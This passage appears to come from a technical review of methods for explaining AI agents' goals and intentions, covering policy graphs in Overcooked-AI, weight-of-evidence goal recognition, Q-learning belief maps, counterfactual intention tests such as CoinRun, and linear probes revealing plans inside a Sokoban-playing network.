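- The domain level is for end users and experts in the task, and would relate behaviour to what the system is supposed to do for them.

Yan and colleagues attach a logger to each agent written in Jason, a programming language for BDI agents. The logger records events such as a new perception, an incoming message, the creation or suspension of a goal, the choice of a plan, and the success or failure of an action. The framework describes the logged events in sentences that together form a narrative of what the agent did. It then maps groups of lower-level events to events at the level above.

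When a user asks about an event, the framework answers with its causes, which are other events in the same narrative. At the implementation level, the answer is the closest goal in the same intention. At the design level, it is the closest event that led to the one the user asked about. The agent acted because it had formed an intention, and it formed the intention because it had adopted a goal.

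If a kitchen assistant worked this way, a developer could learn that the chopping command had finished without an error, and a designer could see that the agent had chopped the tomato because it intended to make a salad. A cook would want to hear that a guest had ordered the salad. That explanation belongs to the domain level, which Yan and colleagues have left for future work, so the framework doesn't yet have an explanation for the cook, who most resembles a player in the kitchen study. Yan and colleagues built a prototype for the other two levels and demonstrated it on an example, but they report no test with users.

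Separate levels give each user less to read, because they see only one account at a time, but may make mistakes harder to catch. A player who reads "Boil the water for the pasta meal" sees the action and the goal together and can notice that the meal is wrong. Someone who reads only goals could miss an action that doesn't serve them, and someone who reads only "Boil the water" isn't told which meal it is for.

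*AgentSpeaX Explain Actually* (2026) raises the more technical objection that this framework and similar ones treat extracting a log and generating explanations as engineering tasks, without formally defining what the explanation mechanism does. The phrase "the closest event that caused it" can be ambiguous, because an agent may have adopted several goals shortly before acting. Without a definition of causing that fits how the program runs, nobody can prove that the framework picks the right one. Seegebarth and colleagues could offer such proofs for their plans, although only relative to the planner's model.

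Yan and colleagues suggest that the framework could also work for other kinds of agents, including those built on language models. In a Jason agent, goals and intentions are part of the program, so the logger can record when each one appears and disappears. For an agent whose log contains only observations and actions, someone would first have to infer its intentions.

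## Working out an agent's intentions from a record of its behaviour

A policy graph summarises an agent's behaviour, and an observer can build one from a log. The observer doesn't need to see the agent's program, reward or network, so the method works even for someone else's agent. Early policy graphs helped people see what an agent was likely to do next. Researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center have since extended them to estimate which outcomes an agent is heading for.

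### From a log to a graph

A detailed log may never contain the same state twice. The observer therefore describes each state with a few predicates, true-or-false statements such as "the agent is holding soup" or "the pot is empty". States in which the same predicates are true become one node of the graph.

The probabilities can then be estimated by counting. If the agent was in state s 50 times and went right 40 of those times, the estimate of P(right | s) is 0.8. Counting where each action led gives an estimate of P(s′ | a, s), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Anyone who doubts an estimate can check it against the recorded events.

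The choice of predicates limits what the graph can show. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that goes up at a traffic light only when the light is green. If the predicates record only whether the light is red, yellow and green fall into the same node, and the agent seems to go up now and then for no reason.

### Reading off the next action

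Each edge of a policy graph covers a single move. In a system that Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah published in 2017, users could ask when a robot takes an action, why it took one, and what it would do in a given situation. The answer to "why" was an action-based explanation, which listed conditions, for example that the robot goes north when it has a part and is south of the delivery area. A cook could explain in the same way that she put the pot on the hob because the pot was full and the hob was free, which may be true but omits her goal of making pasta.

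People can still learn a lot about an agent's next move from such a graph. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) describes CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries), a method that takes up to 500 recorded steps, groups similar states automatically, and labels each group with predicates written by users.

Liu and colleagues tested CAPS on Mountain Car, a task in which a car must get from the bottom of a valley to a flag on the right-hand hill. Driving straight at the flag fails, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up momentum. They showed each of 163 online workers one of three frames from an episode. Some workers also saw a CAPS graph or one of two older kinds of policy graph. Those with a graph said which node matched the frame, and all the workers predicted what the car would do next.

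With CAPS, 87% named the right action, compared with 47% for the better of the older graphs and 3% for people without a graph. For the node and the action together, the figures were 70% with CAPS and 16% with the better older graph. (The abstract gives 80% and 10%, which don't match the table of results.)

The car has only three possible actions, so the 3% scored by people who relied on intuition is far below chance. However, the written labels on the CAPS graph may account for much of its advantage, since neither of the older graphs had them. The researchers also told participants the right node before asking about the action, and the CAPS graph showed the action on the edges leading out of that node.

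The study is therefore good evidence that a labelled graph helps people predict the agent's next action. It didn't test whether people understood why the car was backing up the left-hand slope. CAPS does give some information beyond the next move, since each node shows how many steps remain and how likely the agent is to fail from there. But it doesn't name an intermediate goal, such as getting high enough on the left to coast to the flag.

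### The probability of fulfilling a desire

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, add goals to the graph. They test this in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents make onion soup. The agents put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, scoop the soup into a dish and take it to a serving counter. Only delivering the soup earns points, so putting an onion in the pot is an intermediate goal.

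The observer starts by guessing what the agent might be trying to do. Each guess is called a desire, though in a belief-desire-intention agent, desires are instead entries in the program. A desire d consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that fulfils the desire when the agent takes it in one of those states. For serving soup, S_d contains every state in which the agent holds soup and faces the serving counter, and a_d is the action "interact".

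The agent's intention toward d in state s is the probability that it will fulfil d from there:

I_d(s) = Σ (over paths from s to a state in S_d) P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path).

P(path) is the product of the action and transition probabilities along the path. A path ends as soon as the agent fulfils the desire, because otherwise the sum would also count later deliveries and could exceed 1.

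Suppose an agent has just picked up some soup. With probability 0.8 it goes to the counter, where it delivers the soup with probability 0.9. Otherwise it does something else first, and later delivers with probability 0.5. Its intention to serve is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues work backward from S_d. Because a graph may contain loops, and therefore infinitely many paths, they stop following a path when its probability falls below a cut-off, usually 1 in 10,000. Without a cut-off, an agent that delivers soup all game long would have an intention to serve close to 1 nearly everywhere, because it will almost certainly deliver again eventually. For one of these agents, they report an average uncertainty of 2.13 bits per step about the next action and state. At that rate, a typical path falls below the cut-off after about seven steps. The intention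 is thus closer to the probability that the agent will deliver soon, and how soon depends partly on the cut-off, which is not a property of the agent.

### Answering "what", "how" and "why"

To answer "What do you intend to do?", the program lists every desire whose intention value reaches a chosen minimum. In the worked example, the answer would be "serve soup (0.82)".

There are two ways to answer "How do you plan to do it?" The simpler method repeatedly picks the next state with the highest intention until it reaches one where the agent can fulfil the desire. This gives a plausible plan but ignores setbacks. The other method samples possible futures from the graph and shows some that succeed and some in which the intention falls below the minimum.

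The answer to "Why did you take this action?" depends on whether the action raises the intention. The program calculates

Σ (over next states s′) P(s′ | a, s) × I_d(s′) − I_d(s).

In the worked example, the intention to serve soup starts at 0.82. Going to the counter raises it to 0.9, and doing something else instead lowers it to 0.5. "To serve soup" therefore explains the first action but not the second.

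This test has a problem because I_d(s) already includes the agent's habits. If the agent always went to the counter, its intention would be 0.9 both before and after the action, so the action would bring no gain. The more consistently an agent does something, the smaller the gain. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues have a second test, which measures how likely the intention is to rise or stay level. They designed it for gambles, such as buying a lottery ticket, but it also covers an agent whose behaviour never varies.

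In an example from the 2025 paper, an agent holding a dish stands in front of a finished pot. Its intention to serve is 0.505, and the action "interact", which scoops up the soup, raises this by 0.08. The plan is to scoop up the soup, go right, go down and deliver. The intention is low because the other agent is near the plates and may be about to take one. In about half of such cases, the first agent leaves the serving to its partner.

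The 2024 paper gives 0.82 for what seems to be the same agent in the same position, but its predicates don't mention the partner. Both figures could be right, since the higher one would be an average over all the partner's possible positions. An observer who ignored the partner would overestimate how likely the agent was to serve in this situation.

### Setting a minimum

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call the minimum the commitment threshold, C. Suppose an agent's intention to serve is 0.9 for 20% of the time, 0.6 for 30% and 0.2 for the remaining 50%. With C = 0.5, the observer attributes this intention to the agent half of the time, and is right in 72% of those cases. With C = 0.8, the observer is right in 90% of the cases where it attributes the intention, but it leaves 80% of the behaviour unexplained. With C = 0.1, the observer always has an explanation, but the explanation is right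 only 46% of the time.

The researchers logged 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps and registered three desires: putting the first onion in an empty pot, adding an onion to a pot that already has some, and serving soup. With C = 0.5, the most explicable agent had at least one intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with a probability of 91%. This agent played in Random 0, a kitchen where the two agents have to pass ingredients across a counter. In Simple, a cramped kitchen, one agent in each pair mostly cooked and the other mostly served. The servers had an intention only about 15% of the time, because they spent much of the game apparently idle.

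An agent that acted at random also seemed to fulfil its intentions reliably. The average covers only states that pass the threshold, which guarantees that it is at least 0.5, and a random agent next to the right tile will eventually do the right thing by accident. The random agent spent less than 0.1% of its time in such states in Simple, so an observer has to check both the average and the share of time before concluding that an agent has a goal.

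The reliability figures also come from the same graph as the intentions, so they are only as accurate as the graph. One check is to build a copy of the agent that picks its actions from the graph's probabilities. For the agent with the 77% figure, using the copy instead reduced the pair's score by only 20 points out of 395. But for another agent in the same kitchen, the copy lost all 108 points when the predicates left out the partner's position, and none when they included it. A more direct check would be to record new episodes and count how often the agent fulfils the intentions the graph predicts.

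Neither paper tested the explanations on people, so we don't know whether they would help anyone predict the agent's behaviour. The explanations should at least use terms the observer understands, because the observer supplies the desires.

### Wanting an outcome and being able to reach it

Calling this probability an intention is a problem when agents are idle. In one episode in Random 0, the program found no intention for about 80 steps. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues saw in the recording that both pots were full of soup, but the agent had no plate. Its partner, who was supposed to pass one, kept passing onions. A person watching would probably say the agent was waiting for a plate so it could serve the soup. The graph gave a low probability of serving, as it would for an agent that did not want to serve.

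The opposite mistake is also possible. If a robot is in a corridor that leads only to a door, it will probably reach the door whatever its goal is, so we learn little about the robot from a high intention there. This is the same problem as with bottlenecks.

Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, traces the problem to the formula. It multiplies P(a | s), which reflects the agent's choices, by P(s′ | a, s), which reflects how the environment responds, and the result doesn't show how much each factor contributes. As a remedy, she proposes the potential intention, which is the highest value I_d(s) could have if the agent chose every action to fulfil d.

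Suppose the intention to serve is 0.1. If the potential intention is also 0.1, the agent is doing everything it can but has no plate. If the potential intention is 1, the agent could serve the soup but isn't trying to. The intention alone wouldn't distinguish these cases. Montese describes this approach as ongoing work and reports no results yet.

Potential intention helps less in the corridor, where the robot's intention and potential intention are both 1 but it had no alternative. To detect this, we would also need the lowest value the robot's choices could have produced. If that is also 1, reaching the door isn't evidence of a goal. A comparison with random actions, like the one MacDermott and colleagues use, would serve a similar purpose.

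It may also be hard to calculate the potential intention from a log, because the agent may never have taken the best action. The graph then has no record of where that action leads. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest that a program with access to the environment could deliberately explore the missing parts of the graph.

Choices and circumstances are especially easy to confuse in traffic. Montese and her colleagues have applied the method to self-driving cars, using data from real driving scenes. The desires they consider include stopping at a stop sign and letting a pedestrian cross. Montese says the graphs can explain individual decisions and identify undesirable behaviour, such as ignoring a stop sign, but she gives no figures in her summary for how well this worked.

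In her main example, a car is changing lanes when another vehicle cuts in from the left, and the car brakes hard. The explanation might be that the car had a high intention to avoid collisions and that stopping helped to fulfil it. But stopping would also have made a collision less likely if a faulty sensor had triggered the brakes and the car had never detected the other vehicle. To tell these cases apart, an observer would need to know whether the car also brakes when the lane is clear.

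The car also had two aims, to change lanes and to stay safe, and gave up the first for the second. Montese notes that existing methods usually look for a single goal or the most probable ones, and don't determine how the agent ranks them. She plans to use potential intentions to work out these priorities. If a car could easily complete a lane change but stops whenever another vehicle comes close, this suggests that it puts safety first.

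### Desires the observer didn't think of

The program can test only the desires that someone has registered. In Random 0, one agent in each trained pair could reach neither the pots nor the serving counter, so none of the three desires explained anything it did. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest adding a desire to put an onion or a plate on the counter between the agents. Their method picks out stretches of an episode in which no intention reaches the threshold, so observers can see where to look for new desires, but they must propose those desires themselves.

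They chose not to search for desires automatically. A purely statistical search could pick up meaningless correlations, and people would have to work out why an agent would want what the search found. An observer who proposes a desire already has a reason in mind. This makes the explanation easier to understand, but the method can also confirm the desires the observer expected and miss stranger ones.

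Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues see no drawback to registering more desires, since this lets the program explain more of the agent's behaviour. But some of the added explanations may be wrong about the agent's purpose. An agent without soup usually has to pick some up before it can serve it, so its intention to empty the pot will be at least as high as its intention to serve. The program would report both, and the two numbers don't show that emptying the pot is only a side effect. The explanation that Lindner and Olz's robot served a coke in order to refill the fridge has the same problem.

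### Comparing rival goals

Instead of asking how likely an outcome is, an observer can ask which of several goals best predicts what the agent has already done. The weight of evidence that an observation o gives for goal g over a rival goal g′ is

log [P(o | g) / P(o | g′)].

The weight of an observation o is positive if o is more likely under goal g than under goal g′, negative if it is less likely, and zero if it is equally likely under both. The weights of successive observations can be added if each probability is conditional on the earlier observations.

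The delivery robot that moved right, right, up, right, up can serve as an example. The rival goals are the door, three cells right and two up, and the desk, six cells right and four up. If the robot chooses at random among the shortest routes, the natural logarithm gives these weights:

| Move | Probability if heading for the door | Probability if heading for the desk | Weight for the door |
|---|---|---|---|
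| Right | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.56 | −0.11 |
| Up | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.13 |
| Up | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The total is 0.74, the logarithm of the door's roughly twofold advantage over the desk. Nearly all of it comes from the last move, which took the robot into the door's cell. That move would be the best single piece of evidence to give someone who asked why we think the robot was going to the door.

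Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024) build explanations this way in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*. Their program explains the output of goal recognition, in which a computer infers an agent's goal from its actions. The researchers first studied how people justify such inferences. In one study, 36 people watched clips of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes to storage locations. The participants guessed where the player was taking the boxes and explained why they thought so, or why they had ruled out other locations. The researchers also analysed 132 predictions by commentators at professional StarCraft tournaments.

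People often based their explanation on one telling observation, such as the player standing directly above a box, ready to push it down. Alshehri and colleagues call this the observational marker, and their program identifies it by choosing the observation with the highest weight of evidence. The program's explanations matched people's in over 73% of the Sokoban scenarios. In a further study, people rated its explanations higher than those of the alternatives tested, and in another, it helped people detect illegal fishing better than the alternatives did.

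Weight of evidence handles the corridor better than the policy graph does. A robot that wants to reach the door and one that wants to reach a desk beyond it would make the same moves up to the door, so those moves have a weight of zero. The policy graph would assign both robots a high intention to reach the door.

However, calculating these weights requires a model of how an agent would pursue each goal, whereas a policy graph needs only a log and some predicates. The weights in the table depend on the assumption that the robot takes a shortest route. A clumsy robot might make an unlikely move by mistake, which the observer would count as evidence for the wrong goal. As with desires, the observer also has to supply the list of candidate goals. If the true goal is missing, a goal can fit better than every other one on the list and still be wrong.

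Neither method reveals much about the intentions of an agent that is waiting. The cook without a plate would behave in much the same way whether it still wanted to serve soup or had stopped trying. An observer who can change the kitchen could put a plate within the cook's reach and see whether it uses it to serve the soup.

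## Recording the future an agent expects while it trains

Someone who controls an agent's training can record what the agent learns to expect as those expectations form. A log of what happened to the agent doesn't contain them. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proposed a way to record the expectations of agents that learn Q-values. They also proved that these expectations can't in general be recovered afterwards from the Q-values alone.

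### What a Q-value leaves out

The Q-value of an action is the total reward an agent expects from taking it and then following its policy, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per move. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two moves later adds 0.81 to the Q-value. An agent with accurate Q-values can act well by picking the action with the highest value in each state, without predicting which state comes next.

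In two hypothetical offices, a delivery robot starts in a lobby beside a kitchen and a storeroom. From either room, one more move delivers the parcel and earns a reward of 1. In one office, moving up from the lobby leads to the kitchen and moving right leads to the storeroom. In the other, the rooms have swapped places. With γ = 0.9, both moves out of the lobby are worth 0.9 in both offices, and the delivering move is worth 1 from either room. The two Q-tables are identical, so someone who has only the table can't tell whether a robot that moves up expects to enter the kitchen or the storeroom.

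A floor plan would settle that question, but it wouldn't show which way the robot will go. The two moves out of the lobby are tied, and a robot that breaks ties by going up can have the same Q-values as one that breaks them by going right. Yau and colleagues' counterexample also uses a single environment with two equally good routes.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) generalises the example of the two offices. Two models of an environment are "value equivalent", for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same updates to the values. This is convenient for planning, because a model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the values. But the omitted details may be the ones someone needs to find out where the agent expects to go.

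One of the NeurIPS reviews of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) pointed out that the paper's proof rests on a single counterexample, so it shows only that an agent's expected future can't always be recovered from its Q-values. If there is one best action in every state and we know where each action leads, we can trace the agent's future from its Q-values. The proof also doesn't apply to post hoc methods that use other information, such as SSX, which finds strategic states from the transitions that a policy produces.

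More can be recovered from agents that can pursue many different goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of goals, an algorithm can extract an approximate model of the environment from its policy. The approximation improves with the agent's performance and the complexity of its goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. These results don't contradict Yau and colleagues, because the robot's Q-values cover only one task. The algorithm must be given the agent's goal each time, so it can recover what the agent has learned about its environment but not an unknown goal.

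### Updating a belief map

Yau and colleagues' remedy is to store a belief map, H(s, a), for every action in every state. Each map gives, for every state-action pair, the number of times the agent expects to take that action in that state, with later occasions discounted by γ. A belief map therefore contains both future states and future actions.

The agent updates its maps and its Q-values together:

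1. It takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′.
2. It looks up the action a* that has the highest Q-value in s′.
3. It moves Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way toward r + γQ(s′, a*).
4. It moves H(s, a) the same fraction of the way toward 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*), where 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the present pair and 0 everywhere else.

Suppose the robot always goes up to the kitchen and then right to deliver the parcel. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let all Q-values and map entries start at 0. After one run, moving right has a Q-value of 0.5 and has 0.5 for itself in its map. Moving up also has 0.5 for itself in its map, but its Q-value is still 0 because the kitchen had no value yet when the robot entered it.

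On the second run, the robot moves up again and updates the Q-value of that move:

0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225.

In the map for moving up, the entry for the move itself rises to

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75,

and the entry for delivering from the kitchen rises to

0 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225.

To check the map against the Q-value, we multiply each entry by the reward for that pair and add the results: 0.75 × 0 + 0.225 × 1 = 0.225. With more runs, the two entries approach 1 and 0.9, and the Q-value approaches 0.9.

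If we multiply every term in step 4 by the rewards, we get step 3, so a map that agrees with its Q-value before an update still agrees after it. Starting everything at zero ensures that they agree at the outset. Researchers sometimes start Q-values high to encourage exploration, and then the two no longer agree. If the delivering move had started with a Q-value of 1, its value would still be 1 after the first run, while the map would account for only 0.5. Yau and colleagues' proof also assumes that the agent keeps its values in a table, so it doesn't cover agents that estimate them with a neural network.

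Agreement with the Q-value doesn't guarantee that the map is correct. A map with the storeroom in place of the kitchen would also add up to 0.9, and the impossibility proof relies on this. We can trust that the map shows the right room because the agent updated it from the same experiences as its Q-values. But the agent chooses its actions by comparing Q-values and never uses the map, so erasing the map after training would not change the robot's behaviour.

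Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation in 1993, before this mathematics was used for explanation. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) defines it as the expected discounted number of visits to each future state, given the present state and action. Multiplying these visits by each state's reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value. A belief map is nearly the same, except that it counts each state together with the action taken in it.

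### Blackjack, a pole and a taxi

Yau and colleagues drew belief maps for agents in three small environments. In Blackjack, the player decides whether to take another card. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In Taxi, a cab drives around a grid to collect a passenger and drop them off. Subtracting the map for one action from the map for another shows how the expected futures differ.

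The NeurIPS reviewers liked the idea but weren't sure what to learn from the maps. One asked what to conclude from the fuzzier Cartpole maps of a neural-network agent, and couldn't see the bias that the Taxi map was supposed to reveal. Another wanted evidence that the maps show the agent's intentions, and suggested training an agent with a known intention or using the maps to change an agent's behaviour. A third asked who the explanations were for and whether they would help those people, which the paper doesn't test with a user study.

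A belief map is useful even when we can run the trained agent and record where it goes, because the agent's expectations may be wrong. If the environment hasn't changed and the agent has finished learning, the two methods should give much the same answer. Suppose instead that someone locks the kitchen after training. A simulation of the office as it now is would show the robot bumping into the kitchen door. The belief map would still contain the kitchen and the delivery, which explains the bumping. The mistaken belief comes from a record of the agent's training, so an observer doesn't have to supply it, as in the earlier example of the wasp in the trap.

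Yau and colleagues gave the reviewers an example of such a mismatch, but one reviewer objected that they had engineered it. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer also asked for evidence that mismatches occur in realistic settings. Such mismatches surely occur, since people often use agents in conditions that differ from training, but nobody has shown that a belief map helps to diagnose them in an environment of realistic size.

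The size of these maps is a serious obstacle. The standard version of Taxi has 500 states and six actions, so there are 3,000 Q-values. Each has a map with 3,000 entries, which makes nine million numbers for a five-by-five grid. Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi take a related approach in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions*, but Towers and colleagues say that neither method has been shown to scale to complex environments.

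A belief map also doesn't separate how soon the agent expects to reach a state from how likely it is to get there. An entry of 0.81 could mean that the agent is certain to reach a state in two moves or that it has a 90% chance of reaching it in one.

Towers and colleagues' own method, which produced the expected rewards in the Ms. Pac-Man survey, predicts the reward the agent expects at each future step but not the states it expects to reach. These rewards can't be recovered from an ordinary Q-value either, but the method needs only one extra output per future step for each action. It doesn't require training from scratch, because a new network can learn from an existing agent's stored experience and imitate its choices. Retrained agents came close to the originals' scores in three Atari games. However, the explanation then describes the new agent, which may not expect the same rewards as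 the old one even if it scores as well.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also separates the future by time step. It gives the expected outcome at each step after an action, whether or not the agent would choose that action.

### Expected and intended states

Yau and colleagues describe their explanations as intended outcomes, but a belief map contains everything the agent expects. Suppose the robot has to pass through a doorway to make a delivery to a desk, and a sensor in the doorway turns on a light. If the robot's state includes the light, its map will contain the doorway, the light and the delivery. Multiplying the entries by their rewards leaves only the delivery, which removes the light, a side effect, but also the doorway, an intermediate goal.

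Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that separates intended outcomes from those an agent only expects. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, though he expects to.

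The definition also covers steps toward a goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and operate the machine, because it would skip either step if someone else had already done it. By the same reasoning, our robot intends to get through the doorway but not to turn on the lamp. An agent never intends an outcome that would occur whatever it did.

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, deal with unavoidable states by calculating how much the agent's choices matter. They take the highest and lowest probability of reaching a state that any reasonable policy could achieve, and call the difference the scope of agency. The intention-quotient places the agent's own policy within that range:

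(agent's probability − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

If the agent reaches the state with probability 0.7, and other policies could reach it with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, the scope is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.75. If a corridor leads only to a door, and policies that never move are excluded, the highest and lowest probabilities are both 1, so the scope is 0 and the quotient is undefined. Policy graphs lacked this comparison with other policies. Cano Córdoba and colleagues applied it to simulated driving, where it could distinguish "intentional" from "accidental" collisions.

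The quotient doesn't filter out side effects, however. A robot that delivers the parcel always turns on the lamp, and one that stays on its side of the doorway never does, so the delivering robot gets the highest possible quotient for turning on the lamp. To rule out the lamp as a goal, we need Ward and colleagues' test, which changes the environment.

Ward and colleagues illustrate the test with CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. In other researchers' experiments, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places did adapt, so Ward and colleagues conclude that this agent intended to get the coin.

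CoinRun shows why a belief map can't replace such a test. During the original training, the agent reached the coin and the end of the level together, so a map recorded then would have contained both. Only the coin earned a reward, so multiplying it by the rewards would have wrongly identified the coin as this agent's goal.

Changing the environment can affect more than the outcome the change is meant to guarantee. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, but it more likely refused because the added sentence made the request look dangerous.

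### What the present would have had to be

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, also collect information during training, but use it to explain why the agent didn't take some other action. When a user asks about an action, their program produces a picture of what the present state would have had to be for the agent to prefer it. This is closer to a feature-based explanation than a state-based one, because the picture doesn't show a state the agent is trying to reach. The explanation is useful because a user who can't retrain the agent may still be able to change its surroundings.

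Singh and colleagues' agent already has a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. They train a second network, the reverse model, on the same experiences in reverse order, so that it predicts the earlier state from the later state and the action between them. To produce an explanation, the world model predicts the state the user's preferred action would have led to, and the reverse model works back from there to a state the agent could have come from.

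This procedure doesn't check whether the agent would choose the preferred action in the generated state. The agent probably would if the reverse model learned mostly from occasions when the agent chose that action, but an agent also tries actions at random while it learns. A simple test would be to give the generated state to the policy and see which action it outputs.

Singh and colleagues tested the explanations with 70 people, who watched an agent fail to make coffee in a small game world. The recipes were deliberately odd (one ingredient was lava) so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had tampered with one object, and participants had to identify the object and what had happened to it from 16 possible answers. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw, beside each snapshot, a generated picture of what the agent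 had expected.

| What the researchers did | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The difference was significant in every scenario. People with the generated pictures were also more satisfied, trusted the agent more and reported less mental effort. They took no longer to answer. The researchers could also mark people's answers, which was not possible in many earlier studies that collected ratings.

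The agents were unusually easy to explain in this way. Singh and colleagues trained each one in a kitchen that never changed, so that it would fail when something moved. A picture of what such an agent expects looks much like the original kitchen, so participants could find the answer by comparing it with the snapshot. A photograph of the kitchen before the tampering might have helped them just as much, but no group saw one.

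The recipe didn't need the non-essential object, yet removing it disrupted the agent, perhaps because the agent had learned to use it as a landmark. Most people who had generated pictures still missed the cause, but ten of the 37 found it, compared with one of the 33 without generated pictures. An explanation from inside the agent has most to offer in this case, because a person who knows the task has no reason to suspect that object.

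## Reading and altering the plan inside a Sokoban-playing network

A belief map records what an agent expects, but the agent doesn't use the map to choose its actions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for expectations in the numbers that a trained network uses to choose its actions. They found what looks like a plan and wrote a different one into the network during play. The agent usually carried out the new plan.

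### Sokoban and the network

In their version of Sokoban, the agent moves around an eight-by-eight grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. It pushes a box by stepping into it, and it can't pull. A box in a corner is stuck there, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent gets a reward for each box it puts on a target, a larger reward for finishing the level, and a small penalty for each step.

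The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is "model-free", which means that nobody gave it a simulator of the game. The network has three layers, and each layer's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Between moves, the network updates all three layers three times. At each update, called a tick, the numbers for a square depend partly on those for neighbouring squares. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

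Researchers already suspected that DRC agents plan, because the agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps before starting. But a complicated set of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues looked inside the network.

### What a linear probe does

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some concept from a network's internal activity. Training the probe doesn't change the network. For each possible answer k, the probe calculates a score,

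score of k = w_k · g,

where g is the list of 32 numbers for one square and w_k is a list of 32 learned weights. It multiplies the numbers in pairs, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest score.

Suppose each square had only two numbers and the probe had only two possible outputs, "up" with weights (1, 0) and "right" with weights (0, 1). For a square with the numbers (0.2, 0.6), "up" scores 0.2 and "right" scores 0.6, so the probe outputs "right".

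Bush and colleagues trained probes for two concepts:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

In both cases the possible answers are the four directions and "never". The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it play 3,000 episodes and then labelled every square with what had happened. They tested the probes on another 1,000 episodes.

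Most squares are "never" squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is calculated for each answer and combines how often the probe is correct when it gives that answer with the share of true cases it finds. The table gives the average F1 over the five answers, where 1 is perfect. The last column is for probes given the contents of the square instead of the network's numbers.

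| Concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Board only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Next push of a box | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

The comparison in the last column is easy to beat, since the contents of a single square are little help in predicting the future. When the researchers also gave the probes the eight surrounding squares, the board-only scores rose to 0.46 and 0.52. The scores from the third layer rose only to 0.90 and 0.94, which suggests that the network keeps most of the information about a square in the numbers for that square.

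A powerful enough probe could compute a route itself, and its success would then be no evidence about the network. These probes have only 160 weights and take input from one square at a time, so they can hardly be solving Sokoban. When Arghal and colleagues decoded plans from a language model, they took a different precaution. They made the decoder output the whole plan at once so that it couldn't use its prediction of one move to compute the next.

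### How the plan forms and changes

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The plans often contained mistakes, such as a missing arrow, but the agent almost always corrected these later.

The paths grow over several ticks, some from a box toward a target and others from a target back toward a box. Several can grow during the same tick. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. A few ticks later, they showed a longer route. In other levels, the arrows first showed two boxes going to the same target, then showed a new route for one of them.

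The researchers also changed levels during play. When they added a wall that blocked a planned route, the arrows moved to another route in all five examples shown. When they removed a wall and opened a shortcut, the arrows changed in three of five examples. In the other two, the agent kept to the longer route. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones.

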